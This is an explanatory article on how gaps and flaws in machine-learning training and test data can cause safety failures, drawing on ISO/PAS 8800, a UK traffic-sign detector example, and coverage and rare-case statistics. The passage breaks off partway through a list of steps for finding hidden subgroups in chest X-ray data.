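# Dataset insufficiencies in machine-learning training data: root causes, safety consequences and countermeasures

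## How training data shapes a model, and how safety engineers describe risk

Training data are the examples from which developers build a machine-learning model. If the examples leave out important conditions, carry wrong labels or contain misleading patterns, the model can fail, and the failure can injure someone if the model helps to drive a car or read a medical scan. A dataset insufficiency is a flaw in a dataset, judged against its intended use, that can contribute to the violation of a safety requirement. Most of the vocabulary comes from road-vehicle safety, where the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a specification on artificial intelligence in December 2024, but engineers in aviation and medicine face the same problem. Machine learning explains how data determine what a model does, and safety engineering supplies the terms for deciding whether the model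 is safe enough.

### Fitting a model to labelled examples

In supervised learning, developers collect inputs and attach to each one a label, which is the output they want. For a traffic-sign detector the input is a camera image, and the label gives the type and position of every sign in it, usually because a person has drawn a box round each sign and named it. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its weights, of which a modern network has millions. Training is a search for weights that bring the model's outputs close to the labels, on average, over the whole collection. For n inputs x with labels y, and a model f with weights w, the quantity to minimise is

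average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the output departs from the label. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the model, calculates for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in that direction and moves on to the next batch. After many thousands of rounds the loss levels off.

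No one specifies what a stop sign looks like. The labels are the only standard of correctness, so training adjusts the weights to fit a wrong label in the same way as a correct one. A condition with no examples adds no term to the training loss. If the dataset contains no snow-covered signs, the model will still produce an output when shown one, but training will never have compared that output with a correct label.

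A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence of quality, because a large network can reach it by memorising them. Developers therefore fit the weights on a training set and use a separate validation set to make choices, such as how long to train or which candidate model to keep. They then estimate the final model's performance on a test set that was used in neither step. They can't use the validation score for this estimate because choosing the highest-scoring model selects partly for luck, so its score overestimates its performance.

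Even a clean test score measures performance only on data like the test data. Developers commonly create the training, validation and test sets by splitting one collection at random, so anything missing from the collection is also missing from the test set.

An overall error rate can also hide failures under rare conditions, because it weights the error rate under each condition by that condition's share of the test images. In an invented example, heavy rain accounts for 1% of the images of stop signs, and a detector misses every sign in heavy rain and 2% of signs otherwise. Its overall miss rate is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 2%, or just under 3%, so a developer who looks only at the total would not see that the detector fails completely in heavy rain. Reporting the result separately for each condition exposes the problem, provided there are enough images of each. If the test set holds only 20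 independent heavy-rain images and the detector gets all of them right, the true miss rate in heavy rain could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If a condition never occurs in the test set, the test cannot measure the error rate under that condition.

### Hazard, risk and the conditions of use

Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm (*hazard*, 2013) and risk as a combination of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be (*risk*, 2013). A car that misses a stop sign and fails to stop is a hazard. The risk depends on how often this will happen while someone is crossing and how badly that person would be hurt. A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what a component must or must not do to keep the risk acceptable. The risk that remains after engineers have applied their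 countermeasures is called the residual risk. It is never zero, so the road-vehicle standards aim for the absence of "unreasonable" risk.

Requirements apply to stated conditions. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, including types of road, weather, light, times of day and other road users. In its 2023 vocabulary, *Connected and automated mobility*, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions a system may meet where its operator deploys it. Some of these conditions can lie outside the ODD, such as heavy rain for a car designed for light rain.

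The input space is the set of all inputs that the model may receive within its operational design domain. For a camera, that means every image of every permitted road in every permitted state, and any dataset is a small, finite sample of it. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), engineers struggle to check such a sample for completeness because the input space is very complex and concepts such as "road object" have no precise mathematical definition to check the contents against.

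### Broken parts, and sound parts that fall short

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) opens the ISO 26262 series, which addresses hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Some malfunctions come from random hardware failures, as when a memory chip wears out. Others are systematic, as when a programmer's mistake produces the same wrong result every time. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy for automated mobility, defines a fault, in the ISO 26262 sense, as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure.

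A sign detector can miss a sign in heavy rain even when the camera and processor work and the software carries out exactly the calculation that training produced. A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. It notes that a system free of the faults covered by ISO 26262 can still behave dangerously, for instance because it cannot perceive its surroundings correctly or handles variations in sensor input badly, and that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. It calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, a term that covers both gaps in the specification and limits of performance. A functional insufficiency can have no effect for years, until a circumstance called a triggering condition turns it into a wrong output. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024) gives the example of a car on a motorway whose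 automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

Dead pixels in the detector's camera are a fault. A network trained on too few rainy images has a functional insufficiency, and heavy rain is the triggering condition. Replacing every part of the car with an identical new one would fix the dead pixels but not the trouble with rain.

ISO accepts that poor training could be read as a systematic fault, but keeps the two categories apart because ISO 26262 covers only departures from an intended function that is presumed safe. The distinction affects how hazards are assessed. ISO 26262 grades hazardous events by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the people involved can avert harm). The mildest combinations receive no safety integrity level, only the label QM, for ordinary quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic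 Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) applies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to a constructed example in which a car wrongly offers a hands-off driving feature on an ordinary road running close to a motorway. The ISO 26262 analysis results in QM because the driver remains responsible for checking that the feature suits the road. The ISO 21448 analysis assigns the same severity and controllability but calls for an assessment of the residual risk. The example includes no accident data, but it shows that a component can be rated uncritical in an analysis of faults while a weakness in what it has learned still puts people at risk.

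ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. It adapts ISO 26262 for AI systems that malfunction and builds on ISO 21448 for AI systems that work as built but don't perform well enough, adding a model of how such shortcomings arise and a clause on data. It also has a wider scope than ISO 21448, which concerns functions that depend on awareness of the car's situation. An engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, for example, falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. ISO 26262 still applies to cars with AI components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, first separates the parts that ISO 26262 covers from the AI system and its models, which need ISO/PAS 8800.

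ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. It sets few numerical targets. ISO judged that uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast to specify in detail what would achieve an acceptably low residual risk, so it asks each project to build its own assurance argument, a structured case backed by evidence. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for presupposing that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this translation is not available for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions and a person must be ready to take over.

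### A detector of UK traffic signs

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a worked example of such a translation. It applies the main steps of the specification to a camera-based traffic-sign detector for UK roads. Richard Hawkins works on safety cases at the University of York, and BSI published the document in January 2025 as a simplified illustration.

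Software first prepares each camera frame, for instance by evening out the light, and may reject frames that are too dark or too noisy. The model then draws a box round each sign and assigns it a type. Its results go into a database of nearby objects, along with information from other channels, and a decision component uses the database to control the car. Hawkins describes both a semantic and a syntactic input space. The semantic input space is the outside world in which the car must operate safely, which he specifies through the operational design domain. The syntactic input space concerns the form of the data, such as image size and resolution.

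Engineers start with the whole vehicle, using an ISO 26262 analysis to set an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. They divide this by the number of stop signs a car will pass in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Because the camera captures each sign in many frames, they also decide how many detections the decision component needs, and they use top speed and worst-case braking to work out how early it needs them. Hawkins gives the resulting requirements but not the intermediate figures. Safety Requirement 1 (SR1) requires the model to correctly detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. SR2 limits false detections, since braking for no reason risks a rear-end collision, and SR3 requires the detected position to be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

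SR1 is measured by frame, which matters for rare conditions. A detector that misses one frame in twenty at every sign meets the requirement, and the car still has plenty of other frames to use. If each sign appears in equally many frames, a detector that misses every frame of one sign in twenty also meets it, but the car drives straight past that sign. Such clustered failures should be expected when the cause is rain or an overhanging branch, which affects successive frames alike.

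Hawkins turned the safety requirements into requirements that the developers' model must meet. Machine Learning Requirement 1 (MLR1) sets a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Average precision summarises, over all settings of the model's confidence threshold, how many of its detections are right and how many of the real signs it finds. The mean is usually taken over the types of sign. A detection counts as right only if its box overlaps sufficiently with the box that a person drew. The measure is convenient because it combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors in one number, but for the same reason 0.90 does not translate directly into 95% of frames or 1.2 metres. Hawkins therefore requires the developers to justify that the threshold satisfies SR1 to SR3.

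Machine Learning Requirement 2 (MLR2) addresses the weakness of averages. The model must reach the precision in MLR1 across six features of the driving environment:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

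The wording leaves open whether the model must reach 0.90 at each level separately or in every combination of levels. If the developers pooled all the conditions into one score, that score could again mask poor performance in heavy rain.

The approximately 52,000 images show 43 classes of traffic sign and come from roads in Germany, although the detector is for the UK. Hawkins sets aside 20% of each class, about 10,400 images in all, as internal test data and leaves the rest for development. The developers train many candidate models on the development data and use the internal test data to choose among them, so "internal test data" is his name for what is usually called a validation set. A third dataset, the verification data, serves as the final test set. People outside the development team assemble it and add extreme and difficult conditions. The developers start training from the weights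 of a network from an autonomous truck, so images outside all three datasets have also shaped the detector.

The collection's 52,000 images are few relative to MLR2. The levels of the six features give 1,728 combinations, though some of these can hardly occur on a real road. If the images were divided evenly among the 43 classes, about 1,200 would show stop signs, too few to cover every combination even once.

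## What counts as a dataset insufficiency

The traffic-sign collection has a dataset insufficiency only if it lacks something, or contains something wrong, that matters for the intended use and can contribute to violating a safety requirement. A shortage of images alone does not qualify. The same 52,000 images can therefore be adequate for one system but not for another.

Hawkins is building a road-sign detector for the UK, so he requires every sign in the images to be one found on UK roads, and the developers remove those that aren't. The German signs they remove would suit a detector for German roads. Removing them doesn't supply missing British signs, which can differ from their German equivalents. The British give-way sign, for instance, carries the words "GIVE WAY", while the German one has no words.

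Changing the safety requirement has the same effect as changing the country. Suppose a car only displays the signs it detects to inform the driver, and its engineers have assigned no safety requirement to the display. Having too few images of heavy rain makes the product worse, but not unsafe by the engineers' definition. If the car brakes based on the same detector's output, the same shortage can violate SR1, the requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes hazard and risk analysis, which ISO assigns to engineers working on the whole vehicle. The people who judge the data therefore rely on requirements that others have derived, and any mistake in those requirements carries over into their judgement.

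General guidance also ties data quality to purpose. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2025), a draft from Japan's AI Safety Institute, tells organisations to make data fit for purpose, weigh quality against cost and accept that errors will occur. In safety work, the requirement limits how much error a team can accept.

### What Clause 11 requires

According to Hawkins's summary, Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define a lifecycle for their datasets, from gathering to maintenance, and to carry out safety analyses during it. In these analyses, developers must find potential insufficiencies in the data, trace them to their root causes and judge whether they could lead to a breach of an AI safety requirement. They then write dataset requirements, which are checkable statements of what a dataset must contain or satisfy. These requirements must address the insufficiencies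 that could lead to a breach and specify countermeasures to prevent or mitigate them. Developers must also be able to trace the links between dataset requirements and AI safety requirements.

The word "potential" means the duty starts before anything has gone wrong. The duty also continues after release, because the lifecycle must allow developers to revise the data when they observe insufficiencies in deployed systems.

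Hawkins's treatment of heavy rain shows most of this sequence. His data requirement DR5 requires samples of each viable combination of the six environmental features. A count shows too few samples with high levels of rain, and the developers add synthetic ones. He doesn't say why the collection had so little rain, although Clause 11 calls for the root cause. He does warn that his example omits some of the specification's requirements. If the cause was, for example, that camera cars usually go out in dry weather, the next collection will have the same gap.

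Hawkins's summary refers to insufficiencies "that can lead to violation of the AI safety requirements", which suggests that the specification also uses the term for harmless shortcomings and then sets those aside. The narrower definition used here excludes harmless shortcomings, but developers have to deal with the same problems under either definition.

How specific the analysis must be is less clear. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026), an NVIDIA study of which explanation methods can supply the evidence that safety standards call for, takes Clause 11.1(b) to include identifying under-represented triggering conditions. It acknowledges that this is an interpretation and that other readings would produce criteria less favourable to the causal methods it recommends. On a looser reading, a team could report only that its data are thin in bad weather. The NVIDIA reading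 seems better, since a team can hardly judge whether a gap might violate SR1 without knowing which condition is missing.

### The nine data-related safety properties

Clause 11 also requires developers to identify data-related safety properties, the qualities a dataset needs for the system to be safe, and to use them throughout the lifecycle. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, written at the chip maker Qualcomm, takes nine from the specification and allows others where an application needs them. The meanings below are adapted from the paper's descriptions of the evidence that would support each property. The examples for completeness and independence also follow the paper, and the others apply the properties to a sign detector.

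| Property | Meaning | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labels follow the labelling rules, and the team knows how often they are wrong | Some annotators box only the visible part of a half-hidden sign |
| Completeness | The data and their descriptions cover the input space and its dangerous situations | The car will drive at night, but no image shows a road at night |
| Correctness | The data match the real thing they are meant to show | Synthetic rain looks unlike rain seen through the car's camera |
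| Independence | No information passes between datasets that should be separate | Successive frames of one video end up in both training and test data |
| Integrity | Storage and processing have not damaged the data | Heavy compression smears distant signs |
| Representativeness | Conditions occur in about the same proportions as in the operational design domain | Nearly all images come from motorways, but the car will also drive in towns |
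| Temporality | The team accounts for the ageing of the data | The images predate the redesign of a sign |
| Traceability | The team can reconstruct where the data came from and how it used them | Nobody knows which images trained the released model |
| Verifiability | Objective checks can show whether the data meet their requirements | A requirement asks for "sufficiently representative" images and gives no measure |

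Accuracy and correctness are easy to confuse. An image of a badly simulated sign is incorrect even if the box around the sign is drawn accurately. Poor traceability does not itself cause model errors, but without records, a team that finds a batch of wrong labels can't tell which of its models were trained on them.

The example for verifiability comes from Hawkins's first data requirement, DR1, under which images must be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's own camera. As a check, he reports that the collection camera has the same resolution and comparable performance. Anyone can confirm the resolution, but whether the performance is comparable is a matter of judgement until someone sets limits.

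Evidence for the nine properties is uneven in public driving datasets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* reviews the published descriptions of three widely used datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. It finds explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability in all three, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. None of the three has explicit evidence of independence. The ratings are the paper's own and cover only the documentation, so a dataset may be better than its ratings suggest. But a safety case needs this evidence, and it is weakest where it would reveal a shortage of heavy rain or an overlap between training and test data.

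Other lists divide the subject differently. Hawkins uses relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, of which only accuracy and completeness appear by name among the nine. AISI Japan lists more than twenty characteristics for ISO/IEC 5259-2, an international standard on data quality for machine learning, with separate entries for balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness. SCSC, the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, names bias, poisoning and omission as problems in training data. Poisoning, which is deliberate tampering, would violate integrity, but a team that looks only for accidental damage could miss it.

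### Failures with other causes

Training data may not be the cause when a car misreads a scene. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) studied more than 2,500 disengagements of automated driving in test vehicles, reported in California for 2021. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. The researchers couldn't determine how many of these began with data, because tracing root causes requires detailed information about a system's internal components, which outsiders don't have. They instead classified the wrong outputs, such as a missed object or a badly predicted path.

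In principle, the error rate of a trained model has three parts:

error = noise floor + model limit + learning shortfall

The noise floor is the error rate of the best possible detector using the same camera images. The model limit is the extra error the chosen network would have even with its best possible weights. The learning shortfall is the further error that arises because training on this dataset produced other weights. An insufficiency in the training data adds to the learning shortfall, as does stopping training too early.

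Nobody can measure the three parts directly, but engineers can change one thing at a time. If the detector misses fewer signs after they add real images of heavy rain, the training data had too few of them. If a larger network does better on the same images, the first network was too small to learn what the data contained. If neither change helps and people can't read the signs in the images, the camera has probably failed to record the information. More images of the same kind won't help, but a different sensor might. The software can also reject such frames, as Hawkins's does, so that the car can switch to a safe state.

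The causes can also combine. When images of heavy rain are rare, they contribute little to the average loss, so training a small network may produce weights that fit dry roads well but wet ones poorly. A larger network or more images of heavy rain could then reduce the error.

Sometimes a dataset is insufficient because its specification is incomplete. Hawkins's simplified list of environmental features includes rain and fog but not snow. If the car's operational design domain includes snow, a dataset without any could still satisfy DR5, because DR5 covers only the listed features. The dataset would be inadequate for its intended use, but the earlier mistake was leaving snow off the list. If developers only add snowy images, the list remains incomplete and the test plan still omits snow.

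Bias is an insufficiency only when it affects safety. Hawkins's collection has far more speed-restriction signs than it needs, but this statistical bias is harmless if the detector still meets its requirements for stop signs and all other signs that matter. The same test applies to social bias. Jama Software (2025), which sells requirements-management tools, points out in a webinar that ISO/PAS 8800 limits safety to the absence of physical injury or damage to health and leaves out wider ethical questions. AISI Japan treats bias chiefly as a matter of fairness, asking whether data over-represent a gender, race or region. A voice assistant that misunderstands some accents is unfair, but if it only chooses music, its training data are not insufficient in the safety sense. A pedestrian detector that misses wheelchair users because its training images show so few of them is both unfair and dangerous,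 so its data are insufficient.

### Training data and test data

An insufficiency in training data causes errors, and one in test data hides them. If the training set has no heavy rain but the test set does, the detector will probably do badly in the test, and the developers can act before anyone is hurt. If only the test set lacks rain, the detector may work well in rain, but nobody has shown that it does. A gap in both sets is the most dangerous, and randomly splitting one collection of data tends to produce it.

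Test data don't change the model, so a poor test set contributes to a missed stop sign indirectly, by letting the developers release a detector that would have failed a better test. Validation data can do harm in a similar way. Hawkins's developers choose among many candidate models by their scores on the internal test data, and if those data lack rain, the scores won't reflect how well each candidate handles it.

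Development and verification data therefore need different contents. Hawkins wants the development data balanced across types of sign but says verification data should not be balanced in the same way. His verification set has extra images at the extremes of each environmental feature, and images of combinations that experts consider hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. A shortage of such images would be an insufficiency in the verification set even if the training set had enough of them.

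### Hard cases

Balanced data can be unrepresentative. Hawkins's fourth data requirement, DR4, is an equal number of samples for every sign in the UK regulations, although drivers pass some signs many times a day and others hardly ever. This mismatch with how often signs appear on the road is an insufficiency only if it leads to errors that matter, and it can prevent such errors for rare but important signs. However, the way developers balance the data can also cause problems. In Hawkins's example, they merge the scarce warnings about particular kinds of wildlife into one class. The detector then can't tell, say, a deer warning from a toad warning, and the merged data don't satisfy DR4 as he worded it. That affects safety only if the car should respond differently to the two signs.

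Conversely, a perfectly representative dataset can contain too few dangerous situations. Suppose 1% of the stop signs a car passes are in heavy rain. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5% of these signs, a team needs 59 independent heavy-rain images and no misses. A test set with the same proportions as the road would need about 5,900 stop-sign images to include that many. A smaller set can match those proportions exactly and still be insufficient to show that the detector meets the requirement in rain.

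A gap outside the operational design domain usually doesn't count as a dataset insufficiency. If the makers have excluded snow, the sign detector doesn't need snowy images to do its job. But a car can still drive into a snowstorm, and Fu and colleagues describe leaving the operational design domain as a safety-critical functional insufficiency. If the detector or a separate monitor must recognise snow so that the car can hand over control or stop, the data for that task need to include snow.

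What counts as an insufficiency can also change when developers change the system's domain. Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report any part of the input space where the AI system doesn't meet its safety requirements. If they respond by excluding heavy rain from the domain, the shortage of rainy images is no longer an insufficiency for reading signs, even if they collect no more images. The exclusion makes the car less useful, and it only works if the car can detect when the rain is too heavy.

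Some gaps do no harm because the model generalises across them. A detector trained on images from day and night, but none from dusk, may still read signs well at dusk. Until someone tests this, the gap is a potential insufficiency, which developers should look for under Clause 11. A good result on enough independent dusk images shows that the gap is harmless only for that version of the model. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* warns that retraining can unpredictably affect properties that engineers have already verified, so developers should keep the gap on record and repeat the test after retraining.

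Showing that a gap is harmless requires a direct test. Priyadershi and colleagues artificially degraded 1,996 driving clips in seven ways and fitted a causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which, to a driving model's results. In all ten repetitions, the graph linked brightness, darkness and image noise to changes in the planned path, but it never linked fog, rain, motion blur or a blocked sensor to them. They note that a missing link may reflect a weak effect rather than a gap in the data. But a simpler comparison of clean and degraded clips found effects for all seven, so a team would have been wrong to conclude from the missing link that rain was safe.

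### Conflicts between properties

Balance and representativeness conflict whenever some signs are commoner than others, and the choice between them affects what the detector reports. Take an invented case in which a dirty, blurred red sign could be a stop sign or a no-entry sign. The odds that it is a stop sign are

odds = likelihood ratio × frequency ratio

where the likelihood ratio states how many times likelier such an image is to come from a stop sign than from a no-entry sign, and the frequency ratio is the number of stop signs for each no-entry sign. Let the likelihood ratio be 10. If the road has one stop sign for every 20 no-entry signs, the odds are 10 × 1/20, or 0.5, which is a probability of one third. In a balanced dataset the frequency ratio is 1 and the odds are 10, a probability of 91%.

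A model that fits the balanced data well will therefore report stop signs too readily on the road. It will miss fewer real ones, which helps with SR1, but raise more false alarms, which makes SR2 harder to meet. On a clear image, the likelihood ratio is so large that the frequencies hardly matter. Developers who know the true frequencies can correct the odds after training, in this case by dividing them by 20.

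The conflict is easier to resolve for test data. A team can include as many heavy-rain images as it needs, report the miss rate in rain separately, and weight each condition's miss rate by its share of real driving to get an overall figure. The weighting works only if someone has measured how often the car will drive in heavy rain.

Completeness can also conflict with correctness. The synthetic rain that Hawkins's developers add fills a gap, but if it differs from real rain, the detector may learn to read signs through an effect that no camera will record, so he has people check random samples of the generated images. Completeness also suffers when developers enforce independence strictly. If all the snow in a collection fell on one town, and the developers keep each town's images together to stop information leaking from the training set into the test set, one of the two sets will have no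 snow. Old images may show outdated signs but also the only severe storm the camera cars ever recorded. Deleting them to keep the data current would lose the storm, so it may be better to relabel the signs and keep the images.

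## Missing and under-represented cases

A dataset can lack a condition or contain too few examples of it. Engineers look for both problems by measuring coverage, the share of conditions in the operational design domain that appear in the data. They choose the features that matter, such as rain and glare, divide each into levels, and count the combinations of levels that have at least one image.

### Counting combinations

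DR5, the completeness requirement in the traffic-sign example, requires samples of every viable combination of environmental features, out of 1,728 in total. Hawkins wants the features of concern to be present for all 43 classes of sign, which raises the total to 74,304. The development data contain about 41,600 images. If each image shows one sign, it can cover only one combination, so even a perfectly planned dataset of this size would leave at least 44% of the combinations without a sample.

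Only "viable" combinations count, so engineers can exclude those that cannot occur. If they assume that glare comes only from the sun and exclude every combination of glare and darkness, 1,296 combinations per class remain, or 55,728 in total, which is still more than the number of images. The assumption is also wrong, because oncoming headlights cause glare at night. Excluding a real combination by mistake raises the coverage figure without filling the gap in the data.

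Physics can provide a firmer basis for removal. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, studied a neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. They divided the relative altitude into 100 bands, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which gives 192,000 combinations. They then kept only the altitudes from which a near-collision was still possible:

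largest relevant altitude difference = 100 feet + 3,200 feet per minute × time remaining

With ten seconds left, two aircraft more than about 630 feet apart in altitude cannot come dangerously close, so the network doesn't need to be tested on those cases. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%. Low coverage was to be expected because they had run the simulations for other purposes, but the result shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage, since successive moments of one flight fall into the same combination or a neighbouring one. They also counted only combinations in which the other aircraft flies level. Allowing it to climb or descend, and including the network's previous advice as a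 feature, would have meant starting from 55 million combinations.

A team working on traffic signs has no equation that separates possible from impossible weather, so it has to rely on weather records and judgement. It also has to choose how to divide conditions such as rain into levels. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 requires well-defined coverage but leaves the boundaries between levels to domain standards or, where there are none, to experts. Merging four levels of rain into two would halve the number of combinations and could raise the coverage figure without any new images.

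### Covering pairs instead

Testers who can't cover every combination often try to cover every pair of levels, such as high rain with severe damage to the sign. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the general measure, in which t is the number of features considered together:

t-way coverage = valid t-way combinations in the data ÷ all valid t-way combinations

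The sign detector has three features with four levels and three with three levels, which form 15 pairs of features for t = 2. Three of these pairs join two four-level features and have 16 combinations of levels each, nine join a four-level feature to a three-level one and have 12 each, and three join two three-level features and have 9 each. This gives 48 + 108 + 27 = 183 combinations for each class of sign. Every image contains 15 of them, so about 20 well-chosen images per class could cover them all.

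The method comes from software testing, where experience suggests that interactions among only a few components cause nearly all failures. An ordinary program usually fails every time a fault-triggering combination occurs, so testing that combination once is enough. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a trained model learns from repetition, so one example may not change its behaviour. They therefore measured how often each combination occurred in the training data, as well as whether it occurred at all. In their pilot study with several classical learning algorithms, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, so a team can't infer from an uneven count alone that a model will fail. Adding data did not always remove the effect.

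Pairwise coverage also does not ensure that larger combinations are covered. A dataset with full pairwise coverage could show fog with hidden signs, fog in the dark and hidden signs in the dark in separate images, but never all three together. Some of Hawkins's verification images combine all three. Covering every set of three levels would take 847 combinations per class.

Whether poor coverage predicts errors depends on the features used to measure coverage. Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, its average pixel value, and its place on a map that groups similar images. They counted a test image as covered if every pair of its feature values had occurred in training. With digits rotated by 15 degrees, accuracy was 96% on the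 covered images and 81% on the others. At 45 degrees, it was 49% and 18%.

Cody and colleagues offer this to rebut critics who had found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural inputs, but their own figures are less clear-cut. In the rotated images, the share of pairs new to the network stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. When they left out the map, coverage and error did not correlate at all, because rotation hardly changes the remaining features.

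*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that de Gelder and colleagues developed for automated driving. The first is the share of the operational design domain that the recorded driving covers. The second is the share of the recorded driving that fits the defined scenario categories, and it can reveal a missing feature. If camera cars record snow and there is no category for it, the second measure falls, even if the first is perfect.

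### Presence, number and proportion

Rabe's doctoral proposal, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, separates three properties that teams can check for each scenario: whether the dataset has any examples, whether it has enough, and whether their distribution matches that of the operational design domain. He has not yet tested the scheme on real datasets, but separating the properties is useful because a dataset can pass one check and fail another.

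To compare distributions, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, use two measures. Let P be the share of a level in the target distribution and Q its share in the dataset. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D = sum over all levels of P × ln(P/Q)

and Cramér's V, in the form they use, is

V = √(sum over all levels of (Q − P)²/P)

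D and V are both zero when the distributions match and grow as they diverge. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires evidence of representativeness but sets no thresholds, so the researchers propose their own. They rate D below 0.05 or V below 0.1 as excellent, and D of 0.5 or more or V of 0.4 or more as a failure. In their data on relative altitude, about 90% of the bins contained at least one sample, but most samples lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution was much wider. The same data failed on D, at 1.04, but rated as good on V, at 0.17. The target distribution was itself an assumption based on expert knowledge.

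Both measures barely change when a rare condition is under-represented. For example, heavy rain might make up 1% of the driving but only 0.01% of the development images, leaving the dataset with about four such images instead of 416. If the team compares heavy rain with everything else, D is 0.036 and V is just under 0.1, which are both rated excellent. Four images also satisfy Stefani and colleagues' requirement that every bin contain at least one sample. They suggest stricter limits for features that matter more to safety, which would help, but it is simpler to report the number of images for each dangerous condition and compare it with a minimum.

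### Cases too rare to appear in the sample

Some conditions are so rare that even a large, unbiased collection will probably not include them. If a condition occurs with probability p in each of n independent images, then

probability that it never appears = (1 − p)ⁿ

A condition that occurs once in 10,000 images has about a 1.6% chance of being absent from a set of 41,600 independent images. For a condition that occurs once in 100,000 images, the chance is about 66%. A team would need about 300,000 images to have a 95% chance of including the rarer condition at least once, and the model may learn nothing from a single image.

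Missing one such condition may hardly matter, but roads have many of them, such as a sign wrapped in plastic, a sign on the back of a lorry or a sign half painted over. Suppose there are 1,000 such conditions, each with a probability of one in 100,000. Together they make up 1% of the detector's inputs, and the development data will lack about 660 of the conditions. A fleet that passes a million signs a day will meet each condition about ten times a day.

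The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the total probability of everything the sample has missed:

probability that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases

If a team records the condition of 10,000 road signs and finds 30 kinds of condition that occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next sign will show an unrecorded kind is 30/10,000, or 0.3%. This is because 30 of the 10,000 signs would have shown a new kind if they had been recorded last. The estimate doesn't show which kinds are missing or how dangerous they are. It also depends on how finely the team divides conditions into kinds, and it applies only to roads and seasons like those in the sample.

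Both calculations fail on video because successive frames are not independent. If the camera records each sign in 20 frames, an oddity that affects one sign appears 20 times. In the example, none of the 30 rare kinds would then count as seen once, and the estimate would drop to zero although the team had learned nothing more about the road. The absence calculation is also wrong. If the 41,600 images show only 2,080 different signs, a condition that affects one sign in 10,000 is absent with a probability of 81%, not 1.6%. Counting signs instead of frames corrects most of this. For weather, the team should count storms, since one storm can affect every sign on a journey.

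### Subgroups that nobody labelled

All these counts need a record of the conditions in each image, which often doesn't exist. When a subgroup affects performance but has no label, the problem is called hidden stratification. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that in medical imaging, the subsets on which a system fails don't always match the information developers have about the patients.

Slice discovery is a family of algorithms that search for such subgroups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested one on 223,228 chest X-rays from a collection with unusually detailed records. The procedure has five steps:

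1. They trained a classifier on 80% of the images to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart.
2. A second network, trained on ordinary pictures and their captions, converted each X-ray into a list of numbers that describes its appearance.
3. On a further 10% of the images, the algorithm grouped X-rays that looked alike and received similar predictions from the classifier.
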